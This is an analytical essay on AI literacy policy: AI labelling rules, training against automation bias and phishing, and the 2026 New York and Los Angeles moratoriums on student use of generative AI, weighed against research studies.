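Labels cost less than training and reach everyone who sees the message. The AI Act relies on both labels and staff training. According to Lewis Silkin, since 2 August 2026 companies have had to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, and providers of AI generators already on sale had until 2 December to add machine-readable marks to their output.

Fan and colleagues conclude from earlier research that labelling a message as AI-generated does not reliably reduce its influence. In one of the experiments they cite, Isabel Gallegos and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument about a public policy. They told some that an AI had written it, told others that a human expert had, and told the rest nothing about who wrote it. Nearly everyone believed the label they saw, but the labels did not significantly affect how much people changed their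 minds. Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues found that warning people about bias in the text suggested by AI writing assistants did not stop their opinions from shifting towards that bias.

These results are not very surprising, because a label only identifies where an argument came from, and a good argument is no worse because a machine wrote it. Labels have a better chance of helping when the deception is about origin, as with a fake photograph of a real event. Even then, they depend on the honesty of the person who made the picture, and a fraudster will leave the label off. Labelling some fakes can also make the unlabelled ones more convincing. In 2020 Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found that readers were more likely to believe unmarked false headlines when other false headlines carried warnings.

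### Training against overreliance

Many of the mistakes that AI literacy lessons are meant to prevent involve no fraudster. For example, a lawyer may submit a court case that a chatbot invented, or a doctor may accept a wrong diagnosis from a program that is usually right. Psychologists studied this tendency to trust machines too much, called automation bias, in pilots and factory operators long before chatbots existed.

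In 2000 Linda Skitka and colleagues reported an experiment with a simulated flying task. People who had learned about automation bias were less likely to follow a wrong instruction from the computer, but they were no better at noticing problems it did not flag. Training may therefore help people question a visible recommendation more than it helps them notice that something is missing.

Letting people practice with a faulty machine seems more promising than warning them about one. In a 2008 study, Elin Bahner and colleagues trained 24 people to run a simulated industrial plant with a computer adviser, and let some of them experience its mistakes during training. Those people later checked its advice more thoroughly, but this did not stop everyone from following a wrong recommendation. The study is only weak evidence about what might work because it had so few participants.

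A 2025 trial in Pakistan suggests that people remain quite vulnerable to AI errors even after much longer training. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. The doctors diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model. Those given advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for those given sound advice. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may well have helped, but it clearly did not make the doctors immune to bad advice.

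Redesigning a tool can work where advice to its users fails. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that people relied less on wrong AI advice when the program made them think before they could use the advice, for example by giving their own answer first. People liked these designs least, so staff are unlikely to choose one, and an employer that wants fewer errors may have to impose it.

### Users and targets

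Lessons on overreliance teach the people who use a tool, while phishing lessons teach the people attackers use a tool against. Users' own mistakes cause the harm from overreliance, so training that prevents a fifth of the mistakes prevents about a fifth of the harm. But training targets leaves attackers just as capable, and an attacker who fails can try another email, employee or story.

This matters most when an attacker needs only one success, as when one stolen password opens a company's network. Suppose an attacker emails 50 employees, each of whom independently has a 10% chance of clicking. The chance that at least one clicks is 99.5%. Training that lowers each person's chance to 8.3%, about the improvement in San Diego, reduces this to 98.7%. Even if training lowered each person's chance to 1%, it would still be about 40%.

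Attackers can also adapt to what people learn. The most effective email in San Diego fooled many times as many people as the least effective one, and a real attacker can look for the most effective. Language models make that search easier. In a 2024 experiment with 101 people, Fred Heiding and colleagues found that personalised emails researched and written by an AI without human help got 54% of recipients to click on a link, the same share as emails written by human experts. Advice to look for spelling mistakes is of little use against such emails.

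Teaching people about deception does more good when each victim loses only their own money. If lessons stopped one in five of the pensioners who would otherwise have paid a telephone fraudster, losses would fall by about a fifth, although the fraudster could recover some of that by calling more people. A bank or a charity could therefore have good reason to teach the public even if a company gained little from the same lesson. The AI Act's definition of AI literacy includes people affected by AI systems, but Article 4 requires organisations to teach only those who operate the systems on their behalf.

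### When training is still worthwhile

Defenders of training can reply that nobody expects it to stop attacks on its own. If everyone at UC San Diego Health received the same phishing email, a reduction of 1.7 percentage points would mean about 330 fewer clicks. Even if filters, limited access rights and an alert security team stop most attacks that begin with a click, fewer clicks would leave them fewer attacks to stop. That could justify an inexpensive lesson. Ho and colleagues doubt that current programmes are worth the considerable time and effort they take, and note that other researchers have linked phishing exercises to stress and to fatigue from constant warnings. But employees in some studies said they liked the exercises and felt they learned from them.

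This evidence favours short, frequent reminders over a long annual course, because knowledge fades and because the warning emails in Lain and colleagues' study worked as well as lessons. It also gives employers a reason to try interactive exercises that people must finish, and to compare the results with those of an untrained group. Employers that can't make this comparison should at least keep the difficulty of their simulations constant.

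It may be better to train people to report suspicious emails than to train them never to click, because one alert employee can warn everybody. If each of 50 recipients has only a 5% chance of reporting an email, there is a 92% chance that at least one will, and the security team can then delete the message from every inbox. Lain and colleagues found in their 15-month study that employees' reports were a practical way to detect new phishing campaigns, even though the training had not made people click less.

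Technical defences can make some mistakes harmless. A security key, a small device that proves who is logging in, checks the website's address and will not work on an imitation, even one that fools the key's owner. Google said in 2018 that none of its more than 85,000 employees had lost a work account to phishing since it began requiring these keys in early 2017.

A security key does not stop an accountant from willingly transferring money to a caller who uses AI to imitate the chief executive's voice. A company can reduce that risk by requiring a second approval for large payments and a call back to a known number. Staff then need to learn one rule that applies to every request, which is easier than learning to recognise an artificial voice.

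## Chatbots in schools: bans, limits and lessons

Employers train adults in AI because they want them to use it. A school can also ban AI in class, since it owns many of its students' devices and sets their work. In less than four years, New York City's school district, the largest in the United States, has blocked a chatbot, switched to teaching students about AI, and then banned generative AI for younger students.

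### New York changes its mind twice

In November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which could do much ordinary homework. *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reports that Los Angeles banned it that December and New York blocked it on school devices and networks in January 2023. By May, David Banks, then New York's schools chancellor, was ready to "embrace" it. Banks wrote that fear had made the district overlook how AI could help, and that students would need to understand it at work. Four months was too short to show whether the block had helped students learn.

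In March 2026 the district proposed a traffic-light system that put nearly all student use under a yellow light, which left the decision to each teacher. After a backlash, the new chancellor, Kamar Samuels, admitted the draft had "missed the mark" and shelved it.

On 2 September, Samuels and Mayor Zohran Mamdani announced a one-year moratorium on "student-facing" generative AI, meaning software that students use themselves. According to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026), it runs from 2-K, the city's programme for two-year-olds, through eighth grade, when students are about 14, though some press accounts say it starts in kindergarten. The moratorium covers nearly 600,000 students, two-thirds of the total.

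High schools may use AI in five pilot programmes, for at most 50,000 of their about 300,000 students. In one pilot, a program called Edia coaches students through mathematics problems for up to 20 minutes a week and asks them to explain their reasoning. All high-school students must take two 45-minute lessons on how AI works, its biases and its proper uses. Companion chatbots, which imitate a friend or partner, are banned in every grade.

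### The Los Angeles block

Los Angeles went further on the same day and blocked generative AI for students of all ages. Until then, students aged 13 or over could use approved tools after a lesson on responsible use, a district spokesperson told K-12 Dive, an education news site. Blume (2026) reports in *LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use* that senior administrators made the change on their own authority. School board members learned of it at a committee meeting, where some parents had come to demand the same policy.

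News reports also disagree about how many students the Los Angeles block affects. Dale, in *LAUSD students barred from AI use*, estimates 378,000, Michigan Public's *The school year begins in LA with one big change* (2026) says the district has more than 400,000 students, and PBS News' *As Google threatens to cut schools' search access, Los Angeles blocks AI* (2026) says half a million. The larger totals may include students at independent charter schools, so the lowest figure is probably the best estimate of how many students the block affects.

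| | New York | Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|
| Students barred from generative AI | 2-K to eighth grade, nearly 600,000 | All grades, an estimated 378,000 |
| Older students | Two lessons for all, pilots for some | Barred as well |
| Main control | Approval of each piece of software | A web filter on district devices |
| Teachers | May plan lessons with AI but not grade with it | May use AI on district devices |
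| Next step | Advisory report in April 2027 | Committee's proposals by the end of the school year |

### Enforcing the blocks

The Los Angeles filter, Lightspeed, blocks any website or app it classifies as an AI tool on district laptops. Dale reports that it also works on a student's own device while the student is signed in to a district account. A student who signs out or uses a phone can use any chatbot.

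New York City Public Schools' policy page, *A Note from Chancellor Samuels*, describes an approval process rather than a filter. Staff must review every tool for privacy and security before students use it, and the district has promised to add bias and teaching value to the review later. Students with disabilities keep the assistive technology in their individual plans, and English learners keep the tools they need.

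These exceptions matter because generative AI is now part of many ordinary products, including presentation software, translation apps and programs that read text aloud (Klein, 2026, *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything*). Victor Lee, an education professor at Stanford, expects "weird, unexpected edge cases" in which nobody is sure whether the ban applies. San Francisco's face-recognition ban ran into the same problem with iPhones.

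Google Search has caused the biggest dispute, because it puts an AI-written summary above its results. Los Angeles first told students not to interact with the summaries, but students will find it hard to ignore an answer they have already read. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, rated Google's AI search features "unacceptable" for children. In PBS News' *Google's AI search features pose unacceptable risk to children*, Google replied that the nonprofit's test used "ambiguous and contrived queries" unlike real searches.

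In early November, Google said schools that banned AI would lose Search altogether. In *NYC schools’ standoff with Google over AI raises prospect of no search*, Gould (2026) quotes Mamdani's reply that Google was using "its monopoly power to force AI into our public schools." In *How are schools responding to Google’s AI Search controversy?*, Merod (2026) writes that Los Angeles has reportedly used another company's app to block the summaries, and that a board member accused Google of trying to hold districts "hostage".

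Kelly Clancy, a New York parent who campaigns for caution about AI, argued in September that bans would push companies to remove the worst features from their products. Google first responded by making its AI harder to refuse. It could change course if enough districts leave Google, and Ross (2026) points out in *How Will Google’s New AI Search Policy Affect Schools?* that other search engines exist. Districts would still have to check these alternatives for AI features, privacy and compatibility with their other software.

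### The case for limits

The best argument for limiting chatbots in schools is that teachers usually set essays so that students practise writing, and students who have a chatbot write the essay miss that practice. This would be true even if chatbots never made mistakes. The argument doesn't apply to an adult who asks a chatbot to write a letter because they want the letter itself.

Supporters also say that schools shouldn't test a new technology on young children. In Fox Business' *Mamdani bans generative AI for students until 9th grade*, Mamdani said he had yet to see a study showing that AI benefits elementary and middle school students. Children are also less able than most adults to judge an answer or resist taking a shortcut. Rania Abdelghani and colleagues found that French middle-school students with access to ChatGPT gave deep and accurate explanations in only about half of their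 science tasks, and that many could not tell a good question to the chatbot from a poor one.

Privacy is another reason to restrict chatbots in schools, because students may tell a chatbot things they would not put on a school form, and they have little say in which products their school buys. Sorelle Friedler and Nicol Turner Lee, American technology policy researchers, support limits but still want schools to teach about AI. Schools can easily do both, since a class can study how a chatbot works and examine its mistakes on the teacher's screen without every child having an account.

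A one-year pause is also easy to reverse, which fits Collingridge's preference for reversible decisions. Some campaigners want a much longer one. Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (2026) reports that candidates for Chicago's school board are lining up to sign a pledge demanding a three-year moratorium, and Fairplay wants five years (*Welcoming LA Schools’ Ban on Student GenAI Use on School Devices*, 2026). A five-year moratorium would cover most of a child's time in middle and high school, so it needs better evidence than a one-year pause does.

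### The case against them

A school can't control what students do at home. In a 2025 survey by the Pew Research Center, 64% of American teenagers said they used AI chatbots. Ross (2026) therefore argues in *What Do the NYC and LAUSD AI Moratoriums Mean for the Future* that teaching students when to use AI and which thinking to do themselves may matter more than restricting it.

Families also differ in how well they can guide a child's use of chatbots. A parent who works with AI every day can explain why a confident answer may be wrong, while one who works nights, or has never used a chatbot, may not know that the child is using one. If schools stop teaching students about chatbots, children depend more on what their parents happen to know. The block may then widen the gap between students, even though it applies to all of them equally.

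A school block also applies in the one place where a trained adult is watching. Students who still want help with algebra will probably get it from an ordinary chatbot, which will solve the whole problem for them. Schools can partly avoid this by having students do important work in class without devices, but then much of the protection comes from how schools set work rather than from the filter.

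### An experiment with two chatbots

The best-known evidence comes from a Turkish high school in 2023. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues describe an experiment with nearly a thousand mathematics students. In each of four sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised problems, and then they took an exam with no books or AI. The researchers randomly assigned classes to one of three conditions during practice:

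- Some students had a plain chatbot, much like ChatGPT.
- Others had a tutor version of the same model. Its instructions included the correct solution to each problem and advice from teachers on common mistakes, and told it to give hints without giving away the answer.
- The comparison group had only their notes and textbooks.

| Group | Practice score, against the comparison group | Exam score, against the comparison group |
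|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Tutor version | 127% higher | No significant difference |

These are percentages of the comparison group's score, so a student who would have scored 60 on the exam scored about 50 after practising with the plain chatbot. The chatbot helped students finish the exercises, but they learned less from them. Many asked it for the answer. Students who used it didn't think they had learned less, which is a good reason not to leave the decision entirely to them.

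The tutor avoided this harm but did not improve exam results. Its users scored more than twice as high in practice as students who used a textbook, but about the same on the exam. A school could fairly conclude that a tutor is safer than a plain chatbot, but not that it is worth buying.

The experiment can't show which part of the tutor's design mattered. The plain chatbot was right only about half the time, whereas the tutor had been given the correct solutions, so the two differed in accuracy as well as in how much of the answer they revealed. Current models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics, which reduces one source of harm but makes copying the answer more tempting. The exam came straight after the practice, so the results are weak evidence about the effects of using either tool for a year.

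### A two-hour workshop

Schools can also teach students to use chatbots better. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) tested a two-hour workshop at a French middle school for students aged about 13 to 15. The workshop covered how language models produce text and why they go wrong. Students then practised in small groups, predicting whether a question would get a useful answer, asking it, and revising it.

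Two days later these students, and others who had not attended, worked on six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, but nobody told the students that three of the six prompts left out information the chatbot needed.

| Result | Workshop (76 students) | No workshop (40 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Poor prompts accepted | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Good prompts accepted | 74.4% | 79.2% |
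| Follow-up question asked after accepting a poor prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Average score out of 20 | 11.38 | 10.29 |

The difference for good prompts could easily be due to chance, so the workshop doesn't seem to have made students reject everything. Workshop students were also better at judging whether the chatbot's answers were correct. When students in the comparison group replaced a good prompt with their own, their answers tended to get worse, while workshop students could reword one without losing marks. Telling children to "question the AI" without showing them how may therefore do some harm.

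The study has serious limits. The researchers assigned whole classes by timetable rather than at random, so one group may already have been better at science. They tested students only two days after the workshop, and the effects of phishing lessons for adults can fade within months. Students could also use the chatbot during the test, so it measured how well they worked with AI rather than what they could do alone.

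The study also lost more than a quarter of its students. Of the 162 who started, 27 attended the workshop but missed the test, and another 19 did not finish the exercises. Clerc and colleagues attribute the absences to scheduling at the end of the school year. But all 27 were in the workshop group, so if they were weaker or less interested than the other students, their absence would make the workshop look more effective than it was.

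A text-only lesson did worse in an Estonian experiment. In 2025 Brett Puppart and Jaan Aru randomly assigned high-school students either to a group that read a text about how ChatGPT works and where it fails or to a comparison group. The students then solved mathematical puzzles with the chatbot's advice, which was wrong half the time. When the advice was wrong, they followed it in 52.1% of cases. Reading the text did not significantly reduce this rate, and the students who read it rejected more of the correct advice. New York's two 45-minute lessons are likely to do more good if students practise in them, as the French students did.

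Schools also need to check what students do after such lessons, because asking them how they feel about AI reveals little. In the French study, students' answers to a questionnaire about their attitudes to AI and understanding of it barely correlated with their scores.

### What a year's pause can teach

According to Education Week's *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?*, a Stanford review published in November 2026 found that only 52 of the 1,686 papers it examined, about 3%, could test cause and effect. Students generally learned more when AI gave them explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently.

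This supports Mamdani's complaint that companies are selling products to schools without proof that they work, but it also means that the harm to younger students is mostly a reasonable guess. The Turkish experiment involved high-school students, who are older than the students covered by New York's ban.

A pause can reduce this uncertainty only if someone runs good studies during it, and New York's plan is weak on this point. All five pilots are in high schools, so the city will learn little from them about the children the moratorium covers. High schools apply to join, and keen schools with confident teachers are probably more likely to apply. If their students do well, the city won't know whether the software was the reason.

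The district says it is developing "a limited evaluation plan" for the pilots. It could measure their effect on learning cheaply by holding a lottery among the schools that apply and comparing the winners with the losers on an exam taken without AI. Comparing the younger students' test scores before and after the ban would be much less informative, because New York introduced limits on screen time in the same school year.

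### Changing the tool

The Turkish tutor and the Stanford review suggest that schools could give students a tool that doesn't do the work for them, as a third option besides blocking chatbots and teaching children to resist them. Companies have begun to promote this approach. Google's *AI and learning* describes Guided Learning, a mode of its Gemini chatbot that leads students towards an answer instead of supplying it. Ross says Google is extending Guided Learning to classroom assignments and testing similar features in Search.

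Like a machine guard, a good design protects even students who have never had a lesson on AI. But it takes work to build. The Turkish tutor needed a correct solution and a list of likely mistakes for every problem, and a company that only tells its chatbot to "act like a teacher" may get much poorer results. Design also works only while students use the tool, and a student who wants an answer instead of a hint can open an ordinary chatbot in another tab.

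For that reason, schools that offer a redesigned tool probably also need to block plain chatbots, at least on school devices. New York's high-school pilots come close to this combination, since they limit students to a few approved tools and a few minutes a week under a trained teacher. Los Angeles blocks tutors as well as plain chatbots, which is simpler to enforce, but students lose more if some tutors turn out to work.

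Adults can also use the tool on students' behalf. In a 2024 experiment with about 900 human tutors and 1,800 school students, Rose Wang and colleagues gave some of the tutors a program that suggested what to say next. Students whose tutors had the program were 4 percentage points more likely to master a topic, and 9 points more likely if the tutor had been rated poorly before the experiment. Neither district's ban rules this out, because both let teachers use AI.

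### Limits for children and limits for everyone

Restricting a technology for children is easier to justify than banning it outright. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that the state should not restrict people for their own good, but he explicitly excluded children. Britain's age limit for buying knives rests on the same distinction.

The Misuse-Use Tradeoff also looks different for an age limit than for a general ban. A general ban would take AI away from programmers, translators and doctors for as long as it lasted, while a limit that ends at 14 only postpones its use. AI's main benefit to adults is that it saves effort, which often hinders a child's learning. Evidence that a chatbot lowers exam scores is therefore a poor argument for taking it away from an accountant.

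Schools can also enforce an age limit without burdening anyone else, because they already know how old their students are. Outside school, enforcing a limit requires age checks that adults have to pass too. Australia has required social networks to keep out children under 16 since December 2025, and Character.AI, a company that makes companion chatbots, stopped open-ended conversations for users under 18 in November 2025. Both rules depend on estimating or checking users' ages, which takes away some privacy and can be wrong.

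Which chatbots schools should restrict depends on the harm. Martina Meijer, a New York teacher quoted by Mills Rodrigo, wants more restrictions in high schools because teenagers rely on chatbots for emotional support. That is a good reason for the city's ban on companion chatbots in every grade, but a weak one for restricting a mathematics tutor that students use for 20 minutes a week. Meg Leta Jones, a Georgetown professor who studies technology and families, would leave more of these decisions to individual schools and communities, since families within a large district want different things.

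New York's gradual approach seems better suited to older students than a single rule for all grades. A 17-year-old in Los Angeles may use a chatbot at work next summer, but can't practise with one on a school laptop this year with a teacher there to point out its mistakes.
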